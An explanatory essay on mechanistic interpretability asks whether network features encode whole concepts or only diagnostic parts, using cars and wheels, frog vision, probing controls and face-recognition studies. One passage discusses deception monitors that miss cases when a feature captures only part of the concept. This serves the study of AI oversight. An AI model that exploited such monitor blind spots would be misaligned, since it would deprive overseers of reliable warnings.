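# Do Neural Networks Represent Whole Concepts or Only Their Most Diagnostic Parts?

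## Features, concepts and diagnostic parts

An artificial neural network that sorts photographs turns each image into long lists of numbers before it produces a label. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Suppose one of them is high for nearly every photograph of a car and low for nearly everything else. The number might encode cars, but it might encode only wheels, since most photographs of cars show wheels and most photographs with wheels show cars. It is therefore hard to tell from this pattern alone whether the network represents the whole concept of a car or only the part that best predicts it.

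A feature that responds to cars may represent the whole car or only its wheels, and ordinary photographs make these two possibilities hard to tell apart. They predict different responses when tall grass covers a car's wheels, or when a spare wheel leans against a garage wall with no car in sight. The difference also matters when an engineer uses the feature's activation to trigger an alarm, or alters it to change what the network does. Language models raise the same problem for concepts such as deception and refusal, where it is much less clear what the most diagnostic parts would be.

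The wheel is only an example, and real networks may depend on other parts. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), which presents a tool for inspecting image classifiers, describes a usage scenario in which the network GoogLeNet relied mainly on windows and car sides to recognise cars. Wheels and headlights were not among its most important cues.

### Basic vocabulary

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different instances. "Dog" and "the colour red" are concepts in this sense, and so is a unit of information that recurs inside a network but has no name in any human language.

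Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before. Each number belongs to one unit, or neuron. Image networks run the same detectors at every position in the picture, so a layer's activations form a block with two axes for position and a third for the detector, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) explains. A high activation at one spot might mean that a detector for floppy ears has responded there, which raises the network's score for "Labrador retriever".

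Single units are often a poor guide to what a network represents. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described a neuron in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore also study directions, which are weighted combinations of units. If h is the list of activations and v is the list of weights, the sum of their products, v·h, measures how strongly the activations point in that direction. A single unit is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero.

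A feature is a property of the input that a network's internal activity tracks, and researchers usually identify it with a unit or a direction. The feature "fires" when that unit or direction is strongly active. Usage varies, however. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and components of circuits (the subnetworks behind a behaviour) among the things called features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two senses of the term that writers often conflate. The vehicle is the internal state that carries information, and the content is what the information is about. The dispute over cars and wheels is about content. A researcher can measure the vehicle exactly and still not know whether it represents cars, wheels or round dark things near the ground.

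A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. They run labelled examples through the network, such as photographs with and without cars, record the activations at one layer, and fit a simple model, often a logistic regression, to predict the label from them. The fitted weights define a direction in activation space, but this direction is not guaranteed to represent the intended concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives the example of a set of images in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The direction fitted for "basketball" may then represent "orange" instead.

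A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model, trained without labels, that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each list of activations using a few of them. This is written as h ≈ Dz, where h is the list of activations, D holds the dictionary, and nearly all the entries of z are zero. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Researchers look at the inputs on which a latent fires, name it, and often present it as one feature of the model. However, the latent may also fire on inputs that don't fit the name. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from a coffee feature that also responds to coffins, although the two words share four letters and are unrelated in meaning. A latent can also fail to fire on inputs that do fit its name. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes one such failure,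 called absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire on some cases because a more specific latent fires instead.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, while it runs. Adding a multiple α of a direction v changes the activation h to h + αv, which the later layers then use. For example, researchers can use a direction for refusal to make a language model more or less likely to decline requests.

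### Two probabilities and a worked example

A part is diagnostic of a concept when its presence makes the concept much more probable. Two probabilities describe the relation: P(concept given part), the chance that the concept applies when the part is present, and P(part given concept), the chance that the part is present when the concept applies.

In an invented collection of 1,000 images, 100 show cars. Wheels are visible in 80 of the car images and in 20 of the other 900 images, such as those of bicycles and prams. The chance that a randomly chosen image shows a car is 10%. If the image has a visible wheel, the chance rises to 80%, because 80 of the 100 images with visible wheels show cars. P(car given wheel) is therefore 0.8. P(wheel given car) is also 0.8, but the two are equal only because this collection has as many images with cars as with visible wheels.

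Now suppose we use a perfect wheel detector as a car detector. It fires on 80 cars and 20 other images, and does not fire on the remaining 20 cars and 880 other images. It is therefore right about 960 of the 1,000 images, an accuracy of 96%. Its precision, the share of its firings that are on cars, is 0.8. Its recall, the share of cars it fires on, is also 0.8. When a perfect part detector is used as a concept detector, its precision equals P(concept given part) and its recall equals P(part given concept).

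These scores are respectable, although a detector that never fired would already reach 90% accuracy. However, the wheel detector misses every car whose wheels are out of view. A noisy detector that responded to cars as such, but missed 20 cars at random and fired on 20 random images without cars, would have the same accuracy, precision and recall, yet it would still find about four in five of the cars with hidden wheels. The wheel detector is a fragment feature, meaning that it responds to a diagnostic part of the concept and not to the rest.

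The two probabilities can lie far apart. Suppose the same collection also contains taxi signs on roofs and stretches of paved road:

| Cue | Visible in the 100 car images | Visible in the 900 others | P(car given cue) | P(cue given car) | Accuracy as a car detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 96% |
| Taxi sign | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 90.5% |
| Paved road | 90 | 400 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 59% |

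Wheels are often visible in images of cars and are strong evidence that a car is present, so a wheel detector is easily mistaken for a car detector. Other features have only one of these properties. A taxi sign is conclusive evidence of a car but rarely appears, while a road appears in nearly every car image but is weak evidence that a car is present.

Both figures depend on the collection of images. If cars were ten times rarer, 10 in 1,000 images, and the same fractions of cars and other images had visible wheels as before, then 8 cars and 22 other images would have visible wheels, and P(car given wheel) would drop to about 0.27. In photographs of a flooded street, P(wheel given car) would fall sharply because the water would hide the wheels.

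The probabilities also don't show whether a cue belongs to the concept. Freiesleben divides the features that could distinguish sweaters from shoes into four kinds: properties that define the class, such as shape; likely cues that people also use, such as shoelaces; likely cues that people do not use, such as a texture typical of sweaters; and accidents of the data, such as the background. For cars, the wheel is a likely cue that people use, while the road is closer to an accident of the data, since it reflects where photographers find cars. In another dataset, the road might have higher probabilities than the wheel, but it would still not be part of a car.

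### What counts as a part

A wheel is a physical piece of a car. When people apply this example to deception or lying, "part" means other things, and the two probabilities then behave differently.

Sometimes "part" means a component condition, one of the requirements that make up the concept. Williams and colleagues set out the standard philosophical view that to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. Every case of deception involves both the intention and the false belief, so P(part given concept) is 1 by definition for either of them. But P(concept given part) can be lower than 1. A feature that tracked only the false belief would also fire when someone misleads a listener by accident, and a feature that tracked only the intention would also fire on failed attempts to deceive.

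Lying, on the usual definition, involves a false statement that the speaker does not believe. A feature for false statements would therefore fire on every lie, but also on jokes, fiction, role play and honest errors. It would also miss some deception, because people can deceive by feints or by leaving things out, without saying anything false.

"Part" can also mean a subset of instances, as white lies are a subset of lies. Every white lie is a lie by definition, so P(concept given part) is 1, while P(part given concept) is the share of lies that are white. A feature that tracked only white lies would produce no false positives for lying, but it would miss all other lies, including fraud.

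A feature that represents only one condition of a concept fires too widely, one that represents only a subset of its cases fires too narrowly, and one that represents a physical part can make both errors. Someone with separate detectors for the conditions of deception should therefore require all of them to fire at once, while someone with separate detectors for kinds of lie should accept any one.

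### What counts as the whole

The word "whole" is also ambiguous. Its most modest meaning is coverage, the share of a concept's instances on which a feature responds. Coverage is like recall, but it also counts unusual instances, such as burnt-out cars and toy cars, that a standard test set may hardly contain. It concerns the concept's extension, the collection of things that fall under it. Even a perfect score on the available examples leaves open which concept the feature represents. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that a limited set of examples is compatible with more than one concept, so where a person sees a plane, a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

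On a stricter reading, a feature represents the whole concept only if it responds to all the parts. Two kinds of feature might qualify. A conjunction feature responds strongly only when several parts occur together. A completing feature responds fully to any one of several parts, as if filling in the rest. If windows are visible in 90 of the 100 cars in the invented collection, and both wheels and windows in 72, a conjunction feature for wheels and windows covers only those 72. This is fewer than the plain wheel detector covers, so a feature that responds to more of the car can cover fewer cars. A completing feature covers 98, but it also fires at full strength on the spare wheel in the garage.

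A feature is configural if its response depends on how parts are arranged as well as which parts are present. Such a feature could distinguish a car from a heap of the same parts. Olah and colleagues reported a simple configural response in InceptionV1, where a car neuron responds to windows in the upper part of the area it covers and wheels in the lower part. They noted that a network could in principle detect dog heads from a jumble of eyes, fur and snout in any position. They also remarked that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that merely correlates with the object.

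In the most demanding sense of "whole", representing a concept also depends on how the rest of the network uses the feature. Freiesleben says that a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. A unit that represented addition, for instance, would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network would fail at sums it could do before. For Räz, having the meaning of a concept includes representing some of the inferences that go with it, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs, a head and fur. A feature could respond to every car, and to all the parts in their proper arrangement, and still fall short in this sense because no later layer uses it.

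### What the model contains, what a probe reads, what the model uses

The complaint that a network "only encodes wheels" could be about any of three things: all the information in the model's activations, however scattered; the part of that information that a chosen feature or probe (one unit, direction or classifier) responds to; or the part that later layers use to produce the output.

The information in a network's activations, the information a probe reads from them, and the information the network uses can all differ. Activations across hundreds of units might hold enough information to identify every car, including muddy and half-hidden ones. A probe trained on ordinary photographs might read only the information about wheels, because that was enough to get most of the labels right, while the network's later layers might rely on windows and car sides. The probe's failures would therefore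 not show that the network lacks information about whole cars. Even if a better probe succeeded, the network might not use that information.

Barez and colleagues warn that a probe's high accuracy shows that researchers can decode a property from the activations, but not that the model goes on to use it, since the information may be left over from earlier processing. They also warn that a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

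*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, which a successful probe can establish. The system must use that information for its task, so that reducing it without changing anything else makes the output worse. And the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. Harding gives the example of a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One might explain the error by saying that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb, which makes sense only if its activations can misrepresent parts of speech.

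When the feature fires on the spare wheel in the garage, it responds correctly if it is a wheel feature and misrepresents the input if it is a car feature. The firing is the same in both cases. On Harding's account, a representation is incorrect when it leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at how those layers use the signal. If they weigh it together with evidence of windows and doors, it functions as a wheel feature and has responded correctly. If they go straight from the signal to "car", it functions as a car feature with an unreliable trigger. This misrepresentation criterion is open to dispute, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, partly on the ground that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support robust success at a particular task.

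These distinctions matter in practice because engineers use features both to monitor models and to steer them. A monitor raises an alarm when a concept such as deception appears in a model's activations. It only has to detect the concept correctly, whether or not the model uses the same information. If it detects only part of the concept, it misses cases that lack that part, and an operator cannot tell from the missing alarm whether a case is harmless. A steering direction has to affect the later layers. If it represents only part of the concept, removing it may leave the model other ways to produce the behaviour, and adding it may produce only that part, such as wheels without a car. These failures are more likely than a missed alarm to be visible in the output. The same direction can also work badly for one use and well for the other. For example, a feature that activates on very few cars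 may still cause the later layers to produce the answer "car" when an engineer forces it on.

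## How to test whether a feature encodes the whole

Some nerve cells in a frog's eye fire at small, dark, moving things, which the frog then tries to catch with its tongue. Around a pond, most such things are flies. Since the 1980s, philosophers have argued about whether the signal from these cells means "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". Deciding whether a feature represents cars or wheels is the same kind of problem, and the philosophers' answers suggest which experiments to run on a network.

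### What the frog's signal means

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve while using magnets to move objects in front of its eye. One group of fibres responded to small dark objects with curved boundaries. When a large dark square moved into view, these fibres stayed silent if a straight edge came first but responded well if a corner did. They did not respond to a colour photograph of grass and flowers waved in front of the eye. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but stopped responding when the object was fixed to the photograph and the two moved together.

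Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", though they noted that a frog will leap at any small object that moves like an insect and will starve among insects that keep still. Their experiments narrowed down what makes the fibres fire but did not settle what the signal means. If a frog snaps at a pellet on a string, the signal could be a false detection of a fly or a correct detection of a small, dark, moving thing.

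Correlation between a feature and its inputs cannot show whether the feature encodes a whole object or only a part. Suppose a signal means whatever causes it. If someone sees a small fox and takes it for a cat, the fox has caused the "cat" signal, so the signal must mean "cat or small fox", and the person has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. Every false alarm becomes part of the meaning, so finding more causes of the signal only adds to the list of things it means. For a car feature that also fires at spare wheels, that list would include both cars and spare wheels.

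Fred Dretske argued that a signal represents what it has the function of indicating. This allows for error, because things can fail to perform their functions. But functions can be ambiguous. Dretske's example was a kind of ocean bacterium with tiny internal magnets that guide it down into sediment containing little oxygen. A bar magnet can lead these bacteria up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. If the function of their internal magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they have misrepresented the water above, but if it is to indicate the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly.

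Dretske proposed that a creature represents the more distant thing, such as the oxygen-free sediment, only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. By that standard, a network that could recognise cars only by their wheels would not represent cars. The requirement seems too strict, because it would mean that innate senses could not make errors. Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

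Ruth Millikan looked at the signal's consumer, the system that uses the signal. In the frog, this is the machinery that aims the tongue. That machinery spread among frogs because it fed them, which it did only when the signal coincided with food. On Millikan's theory, the signal therefore means "frog food", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error.

Karen Neander argued that the frog's visual signal means "small, dark and moving", because the visual system evolved to respond to things with those features. It cannot have evolved because it responded to nutrients, since the frog's eye cannot detect them. On this view, a small, dark, moving pellet causes no visual error, but a brain-damaged frog that attacks the experimenter's hand misrepresents the hand.

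An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski that separates the two theories. An imaginary species, the kimu, is colour-blind until a mutation gives some members a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy it, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at something red, such as the rising sun, and so avoid predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are no snorf nearby, because only their absence helped the kimu survive. Pietroski thought that it plainly means "red", and suggested planting a red flag among a crowd of snorf, which the kimu would eagerly join. Millikan accepted and defended this consequence of the theory.

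The same disagreement arises over networks. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that correlation alone cannot determine what a network's activations represent, and that researchers also need to examine how later stages use them. They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning and design, like evolution, can give an internal state a function. Suppose training produces a wheel detector because wheels help the network label cars. The detector represents wheels on Neander's approach, because the earlier layers respond to wheels, but it may represent cars on Millikan's, because the later layers use it successfully only when a car is present.

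Experiments on the network can establish what makes the feature fire and what the later layers do when it fires, but not which of these theories is the right interpretation of those facts. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the later stages matter. A person who puts on glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for an object on the right. Their visual system still carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so a lack of information cannot explain the mistake.

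### Six tests

To tell a wheel detector from a car detector, researchers have to break the correlation between wheels and cars, as Pietroski's red flag breaks the correlation between red and safety.

The simplest test is to show a part alone, such as a wheel on a plain background, and compare the feature's response with its response to a whole car. A strong response to the wheel rules out a conjunction feature, which needs several parts, but not a completing feature, which would respond as strongly to a window. A weak response means that the feature either needs other parts as well or depends on a different part. Experimenters should also show a clock and a dinner plate, because a feature that responds to those too may be detecting any round object.

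Researchers can also hide the wheel and leave the rest of the car in view. If the response collapses, the feature depends on the wheel, as both a wheel detector and a conjunction feature would. If the response persists, the feature is not a wheel detector but could still be a window detector, so researchers need to hide each part in turn, and then several at once. Combining this test with showing the wheel alone helps distinguish the three kinds of feature. A wheel detector responds to the wheel alone but not to the car without it, a conjunction feature responds in neither case, and a completing feature responds in both.

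Researchers can test whether a feature is configural by rearranging the parts of a car so that they all stay visible but no longer form a car. If the response stays the same, the feature does not depend on arrangement, although it may still respond to every part. If the response falls, the feature may depend on arrangement, but cutting up a photograph also breaks outlines and creates new edges, so the cuts should leave each part intact. Visual anagrams, whose pieces can be arranged to form either of two recognisable objects, reduce this problem further. Lettvin and colleagues made a similar comparison in the frog, where two or three separate spots moving together produced a weaker response than a single larger spot made by merging them.

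Changing the word order allows the same kind of test in a language model. "Ann, who knows that the shop is shut, tells Bob that it is open" and "Ann tells Bob, who knows that the shop is shut, that it is open" contain the same words, but only the first states that Ann knows the shop is shut. A deception feature that responds equally to both may be detecting a mention of knowledge near a false statement, without tracking who knows what.

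Testing whether a feature covers the whole concept requires unusual instances, such as cars seen from directly above, burnt-out cars and cars under tarpaulins. Researchers need to choose them because they are cars, without first checking whether the feature fires. When the feature misses one, the network's label for the image helps to explain why. If the label is still "car", something other than this feature must be carrying the information. If the label is wrong too, the network may not have learned to recognize that kind of car.

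Even if a feature fires on every image in a random sample of n unusual instances, it could still miss up to about 3/n of all such instances, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 6% for 50 images and 1% for 300. A perfect score also does not show how the feature covers these instances, since a completing feature and a configural one could both fire on all 300.

Near misses have the part but not the concept. For cars, these include bicycles, prams and a rack of tyres in a shop. If the feature fires on them, it isn't specific to cars, but it could be either a wheel detector or a completing feature, so the result needs to be read alongside the results of removing the wheel. If it doesn't fire, it isn't a plain wheel detector, but it could still be a wheel detector that handlebars suppress, so the near misses should differ from one another.

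For deception, the near misses include honest mistakes and failed lies. A feature that fires on honest mistakes but not on failed lies is more likely to track false belief than deception.

All these tests change the input. To find out how the later layers use a feature, researchers have to change it directly, by switching it off while the network processes an image of a car or forcing it on during an image of an empty road. If the network stops recognising cars when the feature is off, the later layers probably rely on it. If forcing it on raises the score for "car" but hardly changes the scores for "bicycle" and "pram", the later layers use it as evidence of a car. If all three scores rise together, the later layers use it more like evidence of a wheel. The forced activation should stay within its natural range, since the later layers may respond unpredictably to values they never received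 in training.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses similar reasoning about a circuit that decides whether two shapes are the same. One of its internal variables represents sameness because of its causal role. When the shapes match, putting the variable into its "same" state does not change the circuit's behaviour. If a neural network carries out nearly the same computation but enters that state for two different shapes, it is natural to say the network has misrepresented them, and this may help explain why it gives the wrong label.

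Interventions can also support a claim based on a probe. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses a probe that uses a network's activations to tell whether there is a black tile on square e4 of a game board. To find out whether the network uses this information, researchers can alter the activation pattern for the black tile and check whether the network acts as if the board had changed.

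### A formula for how parts combine

The responses to separate parts and to the whole can be combined into a single number. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, study the interaction among a set of parts S, which they write as:

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

Here v(T) is the output when only the parts in T are visible and a mask covers everything else, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of parts in S and T. The sum covers every subset of S, including S itself and the empty set, for which nothing is visible. Li and Zhang apply the formula to a whole network's output. In their face-classifier example, the interaction among eyes, nose and mouth measures an effect that appears only when all three are visible. The formula also works for a single feature's response.

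For a wheel and a window, it becomes:

I = v(both) − v(wheel) − v(window) + v(neither)

Suppose that four invented features all respond with 10 to the two parts together and with 0 to a blank image:

| Feature | Wheel alone | Window alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment | 9 | 1 | 10 − 9 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| Conjunction | 2 | 2 | 10 − 2 − 2 + 0 = +6 |
| Completing | 8 | 8 | 10 − 8 − 8 + 0 = −6 |
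| Additive | 5 | 5 | 10 − 5 − 5 + 0 = 0 |

The fragment feature's response to both parts together is the sum of its responses to each, so there is no interaction. The conjunction feature's response to both parts is much larger than that sum. The completing feature responds almost fully to one part, so adding the other makes little difference.

Conjunction and completing features are "whole" in opposite senses. A conjunction feature responds only to the whole, while a completing feature responds to either part as if the whole were there. An average over many features can be misleading because an equal mixture of the conjunction and completing features in the table would have an average interaction of 0, the same as a set of fragment features.

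The fragment feature and the additive feature both have an interaction of 0, so we can distinguish them only by their responses to each part alone. The fragment feature responds 9 to the wheel and 1 to the window, while the additive feature responds 5 to each.

The interaction's sign is also harder to interpret when there are more than two parts. Suppose a feature responds with 10 whenever at least one of three parts is visible, and with 0 to a blank. The formula adds the response to all three parts, subtracts the responses to the three pairs, adds the responses to the three single parts and subtracts the response to the blank, which gives 10 − 30 + 30 − 0 = +10. A strict conjunction feature, which responds with 10 only when all three parts are visible, also scores +10. The pairwise interactions distinguish the two features, because each pair has an interaction of −10 in the first and 0 in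 the second.

A positive interaction does not always mean that a feature detects a combination of parts. Many units subtract a threshold from their input and replace negative results with 0. With a threshold of 3, the additive feature's responses of 10, 5 and 5 would become 7, 2 and 2, and its interaction would rise from 0 to +3. The formula also does not show whether the arrangement of the parts matters, because they stay in their usual places.

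The number of measurements doubles with each additional part, so ten parts require 1,024. Li and Zhang studied a classifier of three-dimensional shapes and grouped the roughly 2,500 points of each shape into 8 to 10 parts. For motorbikes, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the network's output in all five illustrated examples, while the combination of handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered it.

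Li and Zhang warn that interactions might be just a mathematical rearrangement of the network's output, because they always add up to that output whether or not they correspond to anything the network has learned. Li and Zhang therefore checked whether a few interactions accounted for most of the output, whether the same ones recurred in different examples and in separately trained networks, and whether each consistently favoured one category. This was true for most of the tasks they tried, although they could not prove that it must be.

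### Misleading results and how to avoid them

Masking a wheel with a grey rectangle also creates an image unlike those in the training data, and the feature may respond to the rectangle. Suppose that any grey rectangle lowers a feature's response by 3. The additive feature would still respond with 10 to the unmasked car, but its response to each part alone would fall from 5 to 2. Its interaction would then be +6, the same as the conjunction feature's.

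There is no neutral way to fill the masked area. Li and Zhang used the average value over the dataset for photographs, zero for handwritten digits, and the centre of the shape for three-dimensional points. To check that a result does not depend on the choice, researchers can try several fillings and mask an equally large patch that contains no part of the car. They can also compare the result with results from photographs in which grass or snow hides the wheels. In text, rewriting a sentence is usually better than deleting a word, because deletion may make the sentence ungrammatical.

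Probes raise a different problem, because a probe may learn its task from the training labels even if the network does not represent the property. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label.

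Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe was almost as accurate on parts of speech, at 97.2%, but reached only 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the first probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on parts of speech by only 0.1 points.

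Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points vs. 26). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may have been higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

Low selectivity can also be due to the model's activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights, so the score must depend on the activations as well as on the probe's ability to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how few bits are needed to encode the labels given the activations. This reflects both how accurately a probe can predict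 the property and how hard the property is to extract.

A highly selective probe may still detect only part of a concept. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label the word "walk" as a verb without using its role in the sentence. The word is a good clue to the part of speech but not the same thing, just as a wheel is a good clue to a car. A control task shows how easily the probe could have memorised such links. To find out whether it relies on them, researchers need sentences in which the clue fails, such as "we went for a long walk".

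Concept erasure tests whether a network uses a concept by removing the information that a probe uses to detect it. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, researchers replace the activations h with h − (v·h)v. The new activations have no component along v, so the probe gives the same output for every input. If the network then behaves differently, it may have been using the concept, but unchanged behavior does not show that it wasn't.

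That conclusion can be wrong because other directions may carry the same information. Suppose one unit detects wheels, another detects windows, and both are visible in most photographs of cars. A probe might read only the wheel unit. Erasing its direction would leave the window unit intact, and the later layers could still recognise cars. The usual remedy is to train a new probe on the altered activations, erase the direction it finds, and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing.

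Even if a linear probe fails, the network may still encode information about the whole in a form the probe cannot read. For example, suppose two units each take the value 1 or −1, and the image shows a car exactly when the two values match. No linear probe on these units can separate the cars from the other images, but a later layer could do so by comparing the units. Baker and colleagues point to a similar case in biology. The retina's output contains information about object identity, but the brain has to process it further before a linear decoder can read it.

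Erasure can also remove too much. Cars and roads tend to appear together, so erasing a direction for cars may also remove information about roads, and either loss might explain a change in the network's behaviour. Researchers can erase the same number of random directions to measure how much damage erasure does in general. They can also test the network on tasks that involve roads but not cars to see whether erasing the car direction affects those too.

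Another common mistake is to judge a feature only by its top-activating examples, the inputs on which it activates most strongly. The top examples for a taxi-sign detector would all be cars, so a researcher might call it a car feature, although it would miss 95% of the cars in the invented collection of 1,000 images. Looking at weaker activations helps to find false alarms, but to find misses, a researcher must start with a set of cars and count those on which the feature doesn't activate. Researchers have measured the sensitivity of sparse autoencoder latents in a similar way.

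Large networks also contain many units that could match a concept by chance. Landau and Keren describe a mathematical result from Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a given property grows with model size. If researchers search through 100,000 units for the one that best tracks cars, they should test that unit on images they did not use in the search.

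Accuracy can hide misses too, especially when the concept is rare. In *Neural Networks and Denotation*, Allen (2021) trained a small network to predict which piece a chess player would move, then trained probes to read other facts about the board from its activations. White was in check in 4.7% of positions. A linear probe for check had an accuracy of 95%, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.09. A probe that never reported check would have been right about 95.3% of the time, and one that always reported check would have had an F1 score of 0.09, so neither figure is evidence that the probe could detect check.

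## Parts and wholes in human and primate recognition

Faces are the standard example of something people recognise as a whole. They are easy to experiment on because a face has only a few main parts and everyone knows where they belong. Psychologists have hidden, swapped and rearranged those parts for decades to find out what people rely on, and neuroscientists have done the same while recording from cells in monkeys' brains. People depend heavily on how the parts are arranged, but many of the cells that respond to faces in monkeys depend much more on the eyes.

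### Seeing a face as a whole

*Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition* (Tanaka and Farah, 1993) defined a holistic representation as one without an internal part structure. If people remember a face as a single pattern rather than as a set of eyes, a nose and a mouth, they should find it hard to recognise the nose by itself.

Tanaka and Farah taught twenty students the names of six faces assembled from three pairs of eyes, three noses and three mouths. Each part appeared in two faces, so no single part identified a face. In one kind of test, the students saw two noses and had to say which was Larry's. In the other, they saw two whole faces that differed only in the nose and had to say which was Larry. Both tests depend on the same difference between two noses, so a student who had stored the nose as a separate part should do about equally well on both.

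The students also learned a set of scrambled faces. Two more experiments, with 20 students each, compared upright faces with upside-down ones, and faces with houses. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every case.

| Experiment | What the students learned | Correct, part alone | Correct, part in the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal faces | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | Scrambled faces | 71% | 64% |
| 2 | Upright faces | 65% | 74% |
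| 2 | Upside-down faces | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | Faces | 65% | 77% |
| 3 | Houses | 81% | 79% |

Seeing the whole face improved recognition by 9 to 12 percentage points when the face was normal and upright. Seeing the whole made no reliable difference for scrambled faces, upside-down faces or houses. Scrambled and upside-down faces have the same parts as normal ones, so the parts alone cannot explain the advantage.

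Later work has confirmed the basic effect but made it harder to interpret. Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2026), in *Task‐specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, tested 202 British and Malaysian adults, who were right 77.7% of the time with whole faces and 67.6% with isolated parts. However, *Importance of the Inverted Control in Measuring Holistic Face Processing* found that the advantage for wholes was at least as large for upside-down faces (6.5 points) as for upright ones (5.2 points). Leong and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who had learned isolated parts recognised them less well inside a whole face. Some of the original advantage may therefore have come from testing people on the same kind of picture they had studied.

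The composite face effect is more direct evidence that people combine the parts of a face, because it occurs even when they try not to. *The Composite Face Illusion* (Murphy, Gray and Cook, 2017) reviews research on the effect, which Young, Hellawell and Hay first described in 1987. Young and colleagues joined the top half of one familiar face to the bottom half of another and asked people to name the person in one half. The two halves seemed to fuse into a new face, and people took longer to answer than when the halves were out of line. When the faces were upside down, alignment made little difference. An upside-down composite has the same continuous outline as an upright one, so the outline cannot be what slows people down.

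Murphy and colleagues also describe a study of 12 people who could not see for the first three to six months of life because of cataracts. The participants showed little or no composite effect. Seeing an aligned face as a whole makes its halves harder to judge, and the participants judged the halves more accurately than people with normal early vision did.

Researchers disagree about how to measure the effect. In the usual test, people see two composites whose bottom halves always differ and say whether the top halves match. Someone who tends to answer "different" when unsure can distort the score. A newer version adds trials in which the bottom halves match, but its critics think it also measures conflict between two possible answers, which has nothing to do with faces. Scores on the two versions do not correlate, so the two tests probably measure different things.

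Turning a face upside down makes it much harder to recognise. Robert Yin reported in 1969 that inversion harms the recognition of faces more than that of other objects, such as aeroplanes and buildings. In Leong and colleagues' study, people picked the correct face from three options 78.6% of the time when the faces were upright and 53.6% of the time when they were upside down. *Facial inversion effects* reports that people are also worse at recognising an isolated forehead, nose or chin when it is upside down, which suggests that inversion doesn't only disrupt the perception of the whole face.

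The Thatcher illusion is named after a photograph of Margaret Thatcher in which Peter Thompson turned the eyes and mouth upside down. People instantly find such a face grotesque when it is upright, but not when the whole picture is inverted (Utz and Carbon, 2016, *Is the Thatcher Illusion Modulated by Face Familiarity?*). *The Role of Configurality in the Thatcher Illusion* (Mestry, Menneer and colleagues, 2014) sets out one explanation, in which people can perceive the relations between parts in an upright face but are much less able to do so in an inverted one, while their perception of the parts themselves hardly changes. Utz and Carbon call this explanation prominent but controversial.

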